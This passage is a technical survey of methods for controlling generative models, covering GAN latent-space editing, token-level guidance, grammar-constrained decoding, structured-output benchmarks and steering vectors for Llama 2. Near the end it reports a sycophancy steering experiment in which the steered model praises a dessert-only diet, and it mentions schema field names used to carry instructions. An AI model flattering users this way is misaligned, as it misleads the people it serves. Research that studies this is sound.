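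Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception*, applied the same method to 5,000 generated face textures to create varied pedestrians for driving simulations. Large values of α distorted their textures too, so they based the step size on the starting point, with a long step for a face that clearly lacks a beard and a short one for a face near or past the boundary. They also moved each edited code part of the way back towards the average code, which keeps the texture realistic but weakens the edit.

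### Separating age from gender

InterFaceGAN's age direction in PGGAN also makes women look more male. The angles between the directions show why. Shen and colleagues took the cosines of these angles, which are 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for directions that coincide, and compared them with the correlations between the scorer's ratings of the 500,000 generated faces.

| Pair of attributes | Cosine between directions | Correlation in generated faces |
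|---|---|---|
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Smile and gender | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Pose and age | −0.06 | −0.01 |

The two columns nearly match, and the longer study found similar correlations in the training photographs, which the directions have inherited.

The remedy is projection, which subtracts from one direction the part that runs along another. Moving the woman's code 3 units along the age direction also moves it

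$$3 \times 0.49 = 1.47$$

units along the gender direction, towards what the scorer calls male. The projected direction is

$$p = n_{\text{age}} - 0.49\, n_{\text{gender}}.$$

Adding 3p to the code instead gives

$$\text{gender: } 3\,(0.49 - 0.49) = 0, \qquad \text{age: } 3\,(1 - 0.49^2) = 2.28.$$

The edit no longer moves the code along the gender direction, and it keeps about three quarters of the movement in age. To get the full 3 units of age, the user has to move the code 3.44 units in total, which brings it a little closer to the region where identity breaks down. Holding eyeglasses fixed as well reduces the movement in age only slightly, from 2.28 units to 2.22.

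These sums describe movements of the code, and the image may respond differently. Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, report how the scores of 2,000 PGGAN faces changed under unprojected InterFaceGAN edits. An age edit raised the age score by 0.50 and the gender score by 0.35. A gender edit raised the gender score by 0.59, so if the linear picture were exact and the steps equally long, the age edit should have raised it by 0.49 × 0.59, or 0.29, which is close to the measured 0.35 but too low. The eyeglasses direction was a worse control, since it raised the gender score by 0.37 and the eyeglasses score by only 0.24.

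Projection fails in StyleGAN's internal code, w. A small network computes w from z, and people usually edit w because its space, called W, separates attributes better than the space of z does. Almost all the directions that Shen and colleagues found in W are already perpendicular, so projection has almost nothing to subtract. But an age edit in W raised the eyeglasses score by 0.20 while raising the age score by 0.54.

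This can happen because scores along perpendicular directions in W may be strongly correlated. They are uncorrelated in z, whose entries are independent random numbers with equal spread, but the codes in W follow whatever distribution the network has learned. Shen and colleagues believe that StyleGAN learned old age with glasses as a single "style", whose direction happens to be perpendicular to the separate direction for glasses. They suggest that a curved boundary might describe W better. A user who wants the woman to be seventy without glasses can go back to z, where projection does remove them.

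### Learning a direction from edited copies

InterFaceGAN needs a scorer for each attribute. For camera movements and colour changes, ordinary image editing can show the GAN's user what the result should look like. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "Steerability" of Generative Adversarial Networks*, used this to learn directions without any attribute labels. Their objective is

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w}\; \underset{z,\alpha}{\text{mean}}\; \mathcal{L}\bigl(G(z+\alpha w),\ \text{edit}(G(z),\alpha)\bigr),$$

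where w now stands for the direction and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between two images. To learn a zoom, the program generates a picture of a dog, crops the centre and enlarges it to make the target. It then adjusts w so that the generator's output at z + αw comes closer to that target, and repeats this for 20,000 codes. The procedure is self-supervised, because the generator's own images provide the training examples.

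Shifting a photograph leaves an empty strip along one edge. The objective excludes that strip, so the generator has to fill it in. When the researchers moved a daisy down, the generator added sky above it, and when they moved it up, grass appeared below.

Jahanian and colleagues worked mainly with BigGAN, a GAN conditioned on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and learned one direction for each transformation, shared across all classes. The FID rose, indicating less realistic images, when they shifted images vertically by more than 150 pixels or zoomed by more than 8×. Increasing α enlarged a Persian cat only up to a point, and no value of α rotated a pizza.

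The limits also varied by subject. The same colour direction turned red sports cars blue but left fire engines red. A redness direction recoloured a jellyfish, while a goldfinch stayed yellow. In the training photographs, sports cars come in many colours and fire engines are almost always red, although the researchers note that blue fire engines exist.

To test this explanation, they sampled 100 classes for each transformation and measured how much the attribute varied among each class's training photographs and how far the direction could move it. The two rose together for every transformation. For example, zooming worked better on laptops, which appear at many sizes in ImageNet, than on robins, which appear at similar sizes. For straight-line edits the correlation was 0.59 for brightness, 0.37 for zoom, 0.39 for vertical shifts and 0.28 for horizontal shifts. Variety in the data accounts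 for roughly a third of the differences between classes in brightness and less than a tenth in horizontal shifts, so it can't be the whole explanation. StyleGAN also produced green faces, which its training photographs did not contain.

The finding is still a reason to be cautious about rare attributes. Bhowmick and colleagues selected their training textures to cover all ages, but only 35 of about 24,000 came from people aged 71 to 80, so a direction labelled "old" is based on little data from that age group.

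Jahanian and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, data augmentation, adds shifted, zoomed or recoloured copies of the training images, so that the generator sees more variety. The second trains the generator and the direction together:

$$G^*, w^* = \arg\min_{G,w}\,\bigl(\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}\bigr).$$

The first term trains the generator to arrange its codes so that a straight step produces the desired edit. The second trains it against a discriminator, as usual, except that the discriminator now compares the generator's edited images with edited photographs. On handwritten digits, augmentation reduced the error and joint training reduced it further. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, neither method produced realistic edits, and joint training did worst. The results support the idea that training data limits control, but neither method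 reliably extends it.

Some of the trouble comes from moving in a straight line. In *GAN "Steerability" without Optimization*, Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and Michaeli (2020) replaced the line with a curve that keeps the code's overall length constant. The curve's natural end-point gave a plausible zoomed-in picture, while long straight paths gave distorted ones. They also calculated directions for shifts and zooms directly from the weights of BigGAN's first layer. That layer outputs a 4 × 4 grid, so moving the grid's contents by one cell moves the picture by about a quarter of its width. A formula gives the change in the code that comes closest to this effect, about 10,000 times faster than Jahanian and colleagues' training.

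They also describe how the data can link two edits. In many datasets, small objects appear anywhere in the frame but large ones are always centred, so zooming in also moves the object to the centre. Their method lets the user decide whether to allow this.

### Searching without a goal

Another approach is to find the directions that change the image most and have a person look at what each one does. In *GANSpace* (2020), Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. For StyleGAN, they sampled many random z, computed the corresponding w, and used the principal components of those w as controls. The first 20 components contained all the large changes in layout and viewpoint.

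Many components changed several attributes at once. One turned the head and also changed the person's apparent gender. StyleGAN feeds w separately into each of its layers, so Härkönen and colleagues could apply this component to the first three layers only, which turned the head with less effect on other attributes. Other attributes still changed together when edits were limited to certain layers. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and turning a dog's head often opened its mouth.

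They also found "disallowed combinations". An edit that added wrinkles to adults had no significant effect on a child's face, and a lipstick edit had little effect on male faces. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, agree that GANSpace's edits can be highly entangled. They got less entangled edits by replacing principal component analysis with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent factors.

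Shen and Zhou's method, SeFa, needs no samples at all. The first step in many generators multiplies the code by a matrix A and adds a constant, so an edit of αn always changes the result by αAn, whatever the starting code. SeFa looks for the directions of length 1 that make this change largest:

$$n^* = \arg\max_{\|n\|=1} \|An\|^2.$$

The solutions are the leading eigenvectors of $A^{\top}A$, which take under a second to compute. SeFa found directions for hairstyles that no one had a scorer for. It missed eyeglasses because they change too little of the image to rank among the largest variations. Such a search may therefore overlook an attribute that matters a great deal to the user.

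### Words, dragged points and real photographs

Users can also describe the edit in words. StyleCLIP, a 2021 method by Or Patashnik and colleagues, scores attributes with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. In the simplest version, the program follows the score's gradient, as Nguyen and colleagues' plug-and-play method did, until the image fits a phrase such as "an old woman". Added penalties keep the code near its starting point and the person recognisable. Another version turns a phrase into a direction that works on many images.

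Pointing to where part of an image should move is easier than describing it. In DragGAN, the user marks a handle point on the image, such as the tip of a dog's nose, and a target point where it should go. The program changes the latent code slightly to move the content at the handle towards the target, finds the handle's new position, and repeats. The generator redraws the whole picture each time, so the fur and the rest of the head can adjust.

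Odendaal, Kaushik and Halverson (2025), in *DragGANSpace*, tried to speed up DragGAN by restricting its search to GANSpace-style principal components. At one step size, using 256 components cut the average number of iterations from 44 to 19. But ordinary DragGAN needed only 17 at a smaller step size, and the averages come from three random starting points, so the advantage is doubtful.

All these methods need a latent code, and a photograph of a real woman doesn't come with one. GAN inversion looks for the code whose image is closest to the photograph x:

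$$w^* = \arg\min_{w} \|G(w) - x\|^2.$$

The program can search for each photograph's code separately, adjusting the code step by step. Alternatively, researchers can train an encoder, a network that estimates the code in one pass. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the encoder took less than a tenth of a second per image, compared with around three minutes for step-by-step adjustment, but the slower method preserved facial details and identity better.

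Inversion can fail before any editing starts. When Shen and colleagues inverted photographs with PGGAN, the reconstructions were poor, and an East Asian face came back looking Western. StyleGAN did much better, partly because they let each of its layers have a different w. But with that freedom, codes can stray from those the generator normally uses. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *GeoNaviDiff*'s review of earlier work that such codes can reproduce finer details, but edits to them are less stable. The code that best matches the woman's photograph may therefore be a poor one for making her look seventy.

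### Moving directions to diffusion models

Diffusion models reconstruct real photographs better than GANs do, but they lack a comparable set of ready-made controls. Sun and colleagues therefore tried to keep the GAN's controls while generating the image with a diffusion model.

Their controls are individual channels in StyleGAN's layers, which an automatic search selects without attribute labels. To teach a diffusion model one of these controls, such as a smile, they start with a real photograph and use an encoder to find its StyleGAN code. StyleGAN then generates two images, a plain reconstruction and a smiling version. They add the same noise to the photograph and both generated images, and feed each into the diffusion model's denoising network. The difference between the two generated images' activations in the middle of that network represents the smile. Comparing the smiling version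 with the photograph would mix the smile with StyleGAN's reconstruction errors.

Sun and colleagues then apply this difference to the activations from the real photograph. Adding it as a vector would change the activations' overall size, which can cause visible artefacts, so they scale all the activations to points on a sphere and treat the edit as a movement along its surface. They train one network to predict this movement for any of the selected controls, so StyleGAN no longer has to generate the pair of images for each new photograph.

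On a standard collection of faces, GeoNaviDiff's edited images had an FID of 26.78, compared with 75.74 for e4e, an editing method based on GAN inversion, and 53.91 for Asyrp, an earlier method that edits the same diffusion activations but learns each attribute separately. On a measure of unwanted changes elsewhere in the image, GeoNaviDiff scored 0.08, the best GAN-based editor 0.10, and e4e 0.30. Lower is better on both measures. Most of GeoNaviDiff's gain over the best GAN-based editor is in realism. The diffusion model probably can't learn a change that StyleGAN can't make, because its training examples are StyleGAN's own edits.

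In *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models*, Reimann, Buchheim and Döllner (2026) built sliders for a diffusion model without using a GAN. They applied artistic filters to photographs at different strengths, such as thin and thick outlines, and trained an added network on the results. During generation, they subtracted that network's prediction at strength zero from its prediction at the requested strength, and added the difference to the original model's prediction. The subtraction cancels most of what the two predictions share, including the look of the training images.

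In a study, 50 participants preferred these edits in 50% of the usable comparisons, compared with 30% for InstructPix2Pix, the best of three editors that follow written instructions. InstructPix2Pix did better on one of the three tasks, darkening the shadows. Reimann and colleagues' sliders control outlines, contrast and brushwork, and each new slider needs its own training data.

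## Guidance and hard constraints while text is generated

A program can also control a language model without retraining it, by changing the next-token probabilities before each token is sampled. Guidance favours tokens likely to lead to the desired attribute. Constrained decoding sets the probability of any token that would break a formal rule to zero.

Guidance toward a cheerful sentence about a potato would make "great" more likely and "awful" less likely, though "awful" could still appear. If the output must be a potato recipe in JSON, a bracketed format that programs use to exchange data, constrained decoding would block a comma wherever the format requires a colon. Blocking works only for rules whose violations a program can recognise as soon as they happen, as it can with a misplaced comma. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, call such rules "prefix-checkable" and point out that topic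 and formality are not. A letter that opens casually, for example, can still turn out fairly formal. Liang and colleagues draw much the same distinction between hard and soft control in text-control tasks.

### Bayes' rule for one token

The formula for p(x|a) describes whole texts. For the next token, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\text{token} \mid \text{prefix}, a) = \frac{p(\text{token} \mid \text{prefix})\; p(a \mid \text{prefix}, \text{token})}{p(a \mid \text{prefix})},$$

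where the prefix is the text so far. The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so a program can ignore it and rescale the products to add up to 1. The language model supplies the first factor. The second is the probability that the finished text will have attribute a if this token comes next and the model then writes the rest in its usual way.

Suppose that after "The potato salad was" the model has three candidates, and a scorer estimates how likely each is to lead to a positive text.

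| Token | Model's probability | Score | Product | Guided probability | With the score squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| fine | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| awful | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Squaring the scores strengthens the guidance, and cubing them would put "great" ahead of "fine". But any exponent above 1 gives the scores more weight than Bayes' rule does. With accurate scores and an exponent of 1, the program samples positive texts in the same proportions as the model would have written them without guidance. A higher exponent favours the texts with the highest scores, which can lead to caricature, as it did with ControlGAN's pale faces.

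### Where the second factor comes from

The obvious way to score the candidates is to append each one to the prefix and run a classifier on the result. A typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so this would take tens of thousands of classifier runs for every token written. A major difference between guidance methods is how they avoid running the classifier so many times.

Dathathri and colleagues' Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM) adjusts the model's stored activations instead of scoring candidates. For each new token, the program feeds the model's activations to the scorer and computes the gradient of log p(a|x) with respect to the activations stored from earlier tokens. It moves those stored activations a small step along the gradient, repeats this 3 to 10 times, and runs the model again to get the new probabilities. The paper describes the changes as "gradual reinterpretations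 of the past".

Without restraint, this soon produces the textual equivalent of fooling images. PPLM therefore penalises changes that move the next-token distribution far from the original. Before drawing each token, it also blends the two distributions using a weighted geometric mean, with a weight of about 0.8 to 0.95 on the changed one. The method needs access to the model's internals, and it is slow. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) measured 3.1 seconds per token when PPLM steered the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, compared with 0.06 seconds for the model alone.

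FUDGE uses a small classifier that predicts from unfinished text which label the finished text will have. To train it, Yang and Klein cut each labelled text off at every possible point and gave each fragment the label of the whole text. During generation, the classifier scores only the language model's 200 most probable next tokens. FUDGE needs only the output probabilities from the language model.

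Yang and Klein gave GPT-2 the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The second line had to be in iambic pentameter, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time, a fine-tuned model 21%, and PPLM never. The automatic checker is a narrow measure. It rejects loose rhymes and old pronunciations, so Shakespeare's own lines scored only 45%.

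FUDGE also made translations from Spanish more formal. It raised their average score on a formality scorer from 0.41 to 0.48, and the translations matched the reference versions as well as before (22.2 on a standard measure of overlap, against 22.0). A separate model that rewrote the finished translations in a formal style reached 0.97, but the overlap fell to 9.6 because much of the meaning was lost. FUDGE probably changed the formality less and preserved more of the meaning because the translation model's own probabilities remained one of the two factors.

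GeDi obtains its scores from a small language model trained with control codes, in the manner of CTRL. One code stands for the wanted attribute a and another for its opposite, ā. If the two are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(a \mid \text{prefix}, \text{token}) = \frac{p(\text{prefix}, \text{token} \mid a)}{p(\text{prefix}, \text{token} \mid a) + p(\text{prefix}, \text{token} \mid \bar a)}.$$

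A language model computes probabilities for its whole vocabulary in one run, so two runs of the small model, one per code, are enough to score every candidate token. Krause and colleagues used a 345-million-parameter model to steer the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. Generating each token this way took 0.095 seconds. They raised the scores to a power above 1 and removed some low-scoring candidates.

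Comparing the two codes cancels whatever they have in common. A small model trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability under both the positive and the negative code, so GeDi does not favour that word. When Krause and colleagues generated text directly from the small model, it tended to turn any prompt into a film review.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, replaced the two codes with two models. They fine-tuned an "expert" on text with the wanted attribute and an "anti-expert" on text with the unwanted one, and combined them with the base model:

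$$\tilde p(\text{token}) \propto p(\text{token}) \left(\frac{p^{+}(\text{token})}{p^{-}(\text{token})}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If the expert gives "great" a probability of 0.3 and the anti-expert gives it 0.1, the ratio is 3, and a strength of α = 2 multiplies the token's weight by 9. The ratio can also be large for a token that makes no sense in context, so Liu and colleagues first discard the base model's improbable candidates. The two small models then reweight only plausible ones.

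DExperts has to run three models for every token, but it doesn't need access to the base model's weights. Liu and colleagues steered a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's public interface, which returned only the 100 most probable tokens at each step. In their toxicity tests, about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training were enough to produce a useful pair of small models.

Guidance of this kind often fails to override the prompt. Liu and colleagues collected prompts that GPT-2 had continued negatively every time, then steered it towards positive text. DExperts produced a positive continuation 36% of the time, GeDi 27% and PPLM 9%. Steering also made the text less natural. Perplexity, which is higher when a larger language model assigns the text a lower probability, rose from 29 for unsteered GPT-2 to 46 with DExperts, 58 with GeDi and 142 with PPLM.

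### Using the model as its own scorer

Classifier-free guidance needs no second model. By Bayes' rule, p(a|x) is proportional to p(x|a)/p(x), so a generator that can run both with and without a condition can serve as its own scorer. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, brought this technique from image diffusion to text, with the user's prompt as the condition:

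$$\hat p(\text{token}) \propto p(\text{token} \mid \text{prefix}) \left(\frac{p(\text{token} \mid \text{prompt}, \text{prefix})}{p(\text{token} \mid \text{prefix})}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

At γ = 1 the formula is equivalent to ordinary prompting, and higher values give the prompt more influence. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a subtraction, much like the one in Reimann and colleagues' image sliders. Diffusion models need special training to run without their condition, but a language model doesn't, because the program can leave out the prompt.

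In one example, Sanchez and colleagues told a chat model to respond enthusiastically and asked it about the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The model gave a plain summary instead. With γ = 5, its answer began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!" A user can also replace the missing prompt with one describing what they don't want, which pushes the text away from it.

The method nearly doubles the computation, because the model runs twice per token. With γ = 1.5, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model improved from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored 77.9%. But the same setting lowered accuracy on trivia questions for all four sizes of LLaMA. On school mathematics problems, mild guidance raised accuracy. Strong guidance still produced answers in the right format, but more of them were wrong.

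*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, classes DExperts as contrastive decoding, a family of methods that amplify the difference between two sets of predictions. Another method in this family makes a model rely more on a supplied document by contrasting the model's predictions with and without it.

With all these methods, someone has to choose the guidance strength. Zhou and Van de Cruys (2026) argue in *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* that no single strength is right for a whole text. They worked with diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps. They used reinforcement learning to train a small policy to choose among 13 strengths during generation, rewarding it only for the finished text. On three tasks, including changing a sentence's sentiment, the policy balanced control and quality better than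 fixed strengths did.

Controlling several attributes at once adds another difficulty. FUDGE adds the log-scores of its classifiers, which is correct only if the attributes are independent given the text. That assumption can fail badly, for example when a letter of condolence is also meant to be cheerful. *C³TG* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses classifiers for 17 attributes to adjust the token probabilities. It then revises the text repeatedly, using a combined score with penalties to resolve conflicts between the attributes.

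### Looking beyond the next token

If the second factor were exact, choosing one token at a time would do no harm, because each score would already account for every possible ending. In practice the scores are estimates, and the crudest ones are based only on the next token. Yang and Klein tested a program that raised the probability of words from a topic list, and it often kept repeating those words. FUDGE's classifier predicts beyond the next token. One couplet needed a rhyme for "fear" on the tenth syllable. After seven syllables, "clear" would have come too soon, so FUDGE generated "pretty clear".

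No classifier of fragments can reliably tell whether a half-written computer program will run. Generating many complete programs and keeping the best one does answer that question, but it wastes work on drafts that went wrong in the second line. Sequential Monte Carlo methods check drafts while they are being written. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, proposed them for steering language models, and Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, developed them further. The program keeps several drafts, usually ten in Loula and colleagues' tests, and repeats three steps:

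1. Extend every draft by a token or by a larger unit, such as a line of code.
2. Run a checker on each draft, and multiply the draft's weight by the ratio of its new score to its old one.
3. If the weights have become very uneven, draw a new set of ten from the current drafts, with each draft's chance proportional to its weight.

The third step drops most of the weak drafts and copies the strong ones, which then continue in different ways. It can therefore drop a draft because of an early choice whose effects appear only later, whereas ordinary guidance never revisits a token after drawing it.

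Loula and colleagues tested this on data-science programming with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Their checker ran each unfinished program on a test case to see whether it crashed, not whether the answer was right. The share of correct programs rose from 21.3% to 40.7%. Across four tasks, the checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, though the method also writes ten drafts instead of the usual one. In three of the four tasks, it did at least as well as a version that wrote ten times as many drafts and applied the same checks only at the end.

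More drafts can't make up for a generator that almost never produces text close to what the user wants. Without the resampling step, the number of drafts needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the distance between the texts the program proposes and the texts the user wants. Resampling helps only if some drafts look promising early on.

### Forbidding tokens with a grammar

Constrained decoding starts from a formal grammar, a set of rules that determines which strings are allowed. In JSON's grammar, an object is an opening brace, then name and value pairs separated by commas, then a closing brace, with a colon between each name and its value. A schema adds further rules, for example that the object must have an "age" field whose value is a number.

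While the model generates text, a parser tracks the text's position in the grammar. Before the program samples each token, a checker works out which tokens could still lead to a complete valid string. A mask sets the probability of every other token to zero, and the program rescales the remaining probabilities and samples from them. For example, if the grammar requires a number after the name "age" and a colon, the mask would block the word "about" but allow the digit 7.

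Checking a model's output against a grammar is difficult because the model's tokens don't match the units of the grammar. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give the example of a formula language with the operators "bvand", "bvor" and "bvlshr". If a model writes "b" and "v" as separate tokens, the checker has to keep track of all three operators as possible continuations. It must also do this quickly for the entire vocabulary. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) presents a way to keep the work at each step small by computing in advance how tokens can combine into units of the grammar.

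In return, the mask guarantees that every partial text has at least one valid ending, so any text the model finishes is valid, however small or badly trained the model is. Guidance can't offer this guarantee. Yang and Klein state that FUDGE cannot guarantee its attribute, since the classifier only estimates whether the text will have it and ignores all but 200 candidates.

The guarantee assumes that the model finishes before it runs out of space and that the checker has no errors. The second assumption has often been false. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) cites earlier work which found that some optimised algorithms let invalid strings through and others blocked valid tokens. In some cases the preparation never finished, even for simple grammars. The paper presents what is believed to be the first computer-checked, end-to-end proof that such a decoder is correct, written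 in the proof language Lean.

### How a mask distorts the odds

Suppose the first token is either A, with probability 0.9, or B, with probability 0.1. Left to itself, the model would reach a valid ending 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. The mask allows both tokens, since each has at least one valid ending, so 90% of the outputs start with A. But among the valid texts that the model would have written without a mask, the share starting with A is

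$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.009}{0.099} \approx 9\%.$$

Whenever the program draws A, the mask forces an ending that the model would otherwise produce only 1% of the time, and that is likely to be awkward or wrong. The user could get the correct 9% by letting the model write freely and discarding invalid texts, but would keep only about one text in ten.

The correct calculation is the same Bayes' rule that underlies guidance, with "the text ends up valid" as the attribute. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states it as a theorem:

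$$p(\text{token} \mid \text{prefix}, \text{valid}) = p(\text{token} \mid \text{prefix}) \times \frac{h(\text{prefix} + \text{token})}{h(\text{prefix})},$$

where h is the probability that the model, writing freely from that point, will produce a valid text. A mask in effect replaces h with 1 for every token that has any valid ending at all and with 0 for the rest.

Özgü and colleagues use strings of five binary digits to illustrate how large the error can be. Their grammar allows 00000 and every string that starts with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. If the model assigns all strings equal probability, each valid one should appear 1/17 of the time. Masking produces 00000 half the time, because the first digit is 0 half the time and the grammar then allows only zeros.

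*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024) named the problem and set the goal of sampling valid texts in the model's own proportions. Doing this exactly is intractable in general, because h depends on every possible continuation. The paper's algorithm, ASAp, starts as ordinary masking. After each text, it records how much probability the mask removed along the way and lowers the probability of the earlier tokens that led there. If the mask removes probability after A only at the second token, a single text starting with A cuts A's share from 90% to about 8%, close to the correct 9%. Real grammars branch far more, and ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge, according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025).

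*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) shows that masking and ASAp differ only in how far they go back after an error. Masking returns to the point just before the forbidden token, while ASAp returns to the beginning of the text. The paper's method goes back a random distance, most often to a recent token the model was uncertain about. This is faster than ASAp but somewhat less accurate in preserving the relative probabilities of the allowed texts.

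Özgü and colleagues estimate h in advance. They let the model write 1,000 texts without a mask, label each as valid or invalid, and train a very small model to predict validity from the parser's position and the candidate token. This is similar to FUDGE's method, but predicts validity instead of formality. Their tool, SHIM, multiplies the allowed tokens' probabilities by these estimates and leaves the forbidden ones at zero, so it keeps the guarantee. On grammars for formulas and database queries, the KL divergence between its outputs and the correct distribution was four to five times lower than with masking. SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp was up to 20 times slower than masking.

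Sequential Monte Carlo can make the same correction by weighting the drafts. Of ten masked drafts in the example above, about nine will start with A and one with B. The program weights each draft by the share of probability the mask left in place, which is 0.01 for A and 0.9 for B. The nine A drafts then have a total weight of 0.09 and the B draft has 0.9, so A's share is again 9%.

Loula and colleagues' tests give an idea of how much the distortion matters in practice. The first two rows show the percentage of correct answers, and the last shows the average drug-likeness score on a scale from 0 to 1.

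| Task | No mask | Mask | Mask with corrected weights | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a planning goal | 6.3% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 41.9% |
| Writing a database query | 53.1% | 55.9% | 59.7% | 62.0% |
| Designing a molecule | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.58 |

Correcting the weights helped with queries and molecules but made no significant difference to planning goals. The full method, which adds resampling and a task-specific checker, produced the largest gains. For planning, this checker simulated a correct plan and compared the result with the goal the model had written. Loula and colleagues suggest that masking does less damage in formal languages like these than in ordinary prose. In theory, masking is certain to distort the model's probabilities, but a user with a good checker for the contents will probably gain more from using it than from removing the distortion completely.

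### Valid records with wrong values

Software companies use constrained decoding mostly for structured output, in which a model has to return data in a fixed format, such as the fields of an invoice. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested OpenAI, Google and Anthropic's structured-output modes, which compile the user's JSON schema into a grammar that in theory guarantees valid output. Every provider supported only part of the JSON Schema standard and could reject a schema outright. For some accepted schemas, extraction was less accurate than when the schema was put in the prompt instead. On company financial filings, with a schema of 369 fields, no model returned a single valid record with either method.

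Even when the output follows the required format, some values are still wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on answering questions by filling in a JSON schema with information from a supplied source.

The sources were encyclopedia passages, scanned documents and meeting recordings, all converted to text beforehand so that the test would not depend on a model's ability to process images or audio. GPT-5.4, which scored highest overall, returned JSON that fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were correct and fewer than half of its records were entirely correct. The best model for each kind of source got 83.0% of the values right for passages, 67.2% for documents and 23.7% for meetings, which had the longest text.

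The strict scoring gave a value no credit if it was "United States" where the answer key had "American", or if it listed the right items in the wrong order. Singh and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning or kept it to a minimum, so the same models might do better in normal use, as might the stronger ones released since. But some of the errors would be hard to catch in any system. One model listed a person's occupation as "American country music artist" when the source supported only "country music artist". The record was valid and the value had the right type, so a format checker would not have caught the error.

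*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) found that masking also removed formatting errors in small models, but left a gap in semantic accuracy that depended on model size. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), which also studies small models, argues that neither accuracy nor valid formatting should be reported alone, because the result depends on the combination of model, prompt, decoding algorithm, schema and validator.

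Renaming a field may change a model's answers, because the model reads field names as part of the text it is continuing. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) treats these names as a place to put instructions, and compares accuracy on school mathematics problems when the instruction appears in different places.

A grammar can guarantee that an age is a number between 0 and 120, but not that it is the right person's age. It can also guarantee that a reply is a well-formed list of steps, but not that the steps are harmless, so instructions for making a poison can satisfy it as well as a recipe for baked potatoes. A strict schema can make an answer worse. If "age" is a required number and the document doesn't give one, the mask blocks "unknown" and the model has to write a number.

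## Steering vectors inside language models

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a program adds to a language model's activations, partway through the network, to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. This happens before the model computes next-token probabilities, whereas guidance and constrained decoding change those probabilities afterwards. Dathathri and colleagues' PPLM also changes activations, but it needs a scorer and a new gradient calculation for every token. Researchers compute a steering vector once, in advance, and then reuse it.

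### Building a vector from pairs of texts

The standard recipe, contrastive activation addition, comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They built vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. For each behaviour, the procedure has five steps:

1. Collect multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other shows its opposite.
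2. Make two copies of each question, and end one with the letter of the first answer and the other with the letter of the second.
3. Run the model on both copies and record its activations at one layer, at the position of the answer letter.
4. For each question, subtract the activations for the opposite answer from those for the answer that shows the behaviour. Average these differences to get the vector v.
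5. When the model responds to a new prompt, add v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations at that layer for every token after the prompt.

In symbols,

$$v = \text{mean}\,(h^{+} - h^{-}), \qquad h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha v.$$

The two copies of a question differ by a single letter, so the subtraction cancels most of what concerns the question's subject.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers per token instead of thousands, and two pairs of sentences about potatoes gave these activations:

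| Pair | Cheerful version | Gloomy version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potato salad | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Baked potato | (4, 4) | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |

The average difference is v = (2, 2). If the activations are (1, 3) at some point in a new text, steering with α = 0.5 changes them to (2, 4), and the later layers compute the next token from those numbers. With α = −0.5, the activations become (0, 2), which should make the text gloomier.

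In one of Panickssery and colleagues' examples, a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. With the sycophancy vector at α = 2, Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model generated "I think that's a great idea!" With α = −2, it generated a warning about sugar and fat. The researchers tried every layer and found that layer 13 worked best in this model, while layer 14 or 15 usually worked best in the 13-billion-parameter version.

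### The assumption of a straight line

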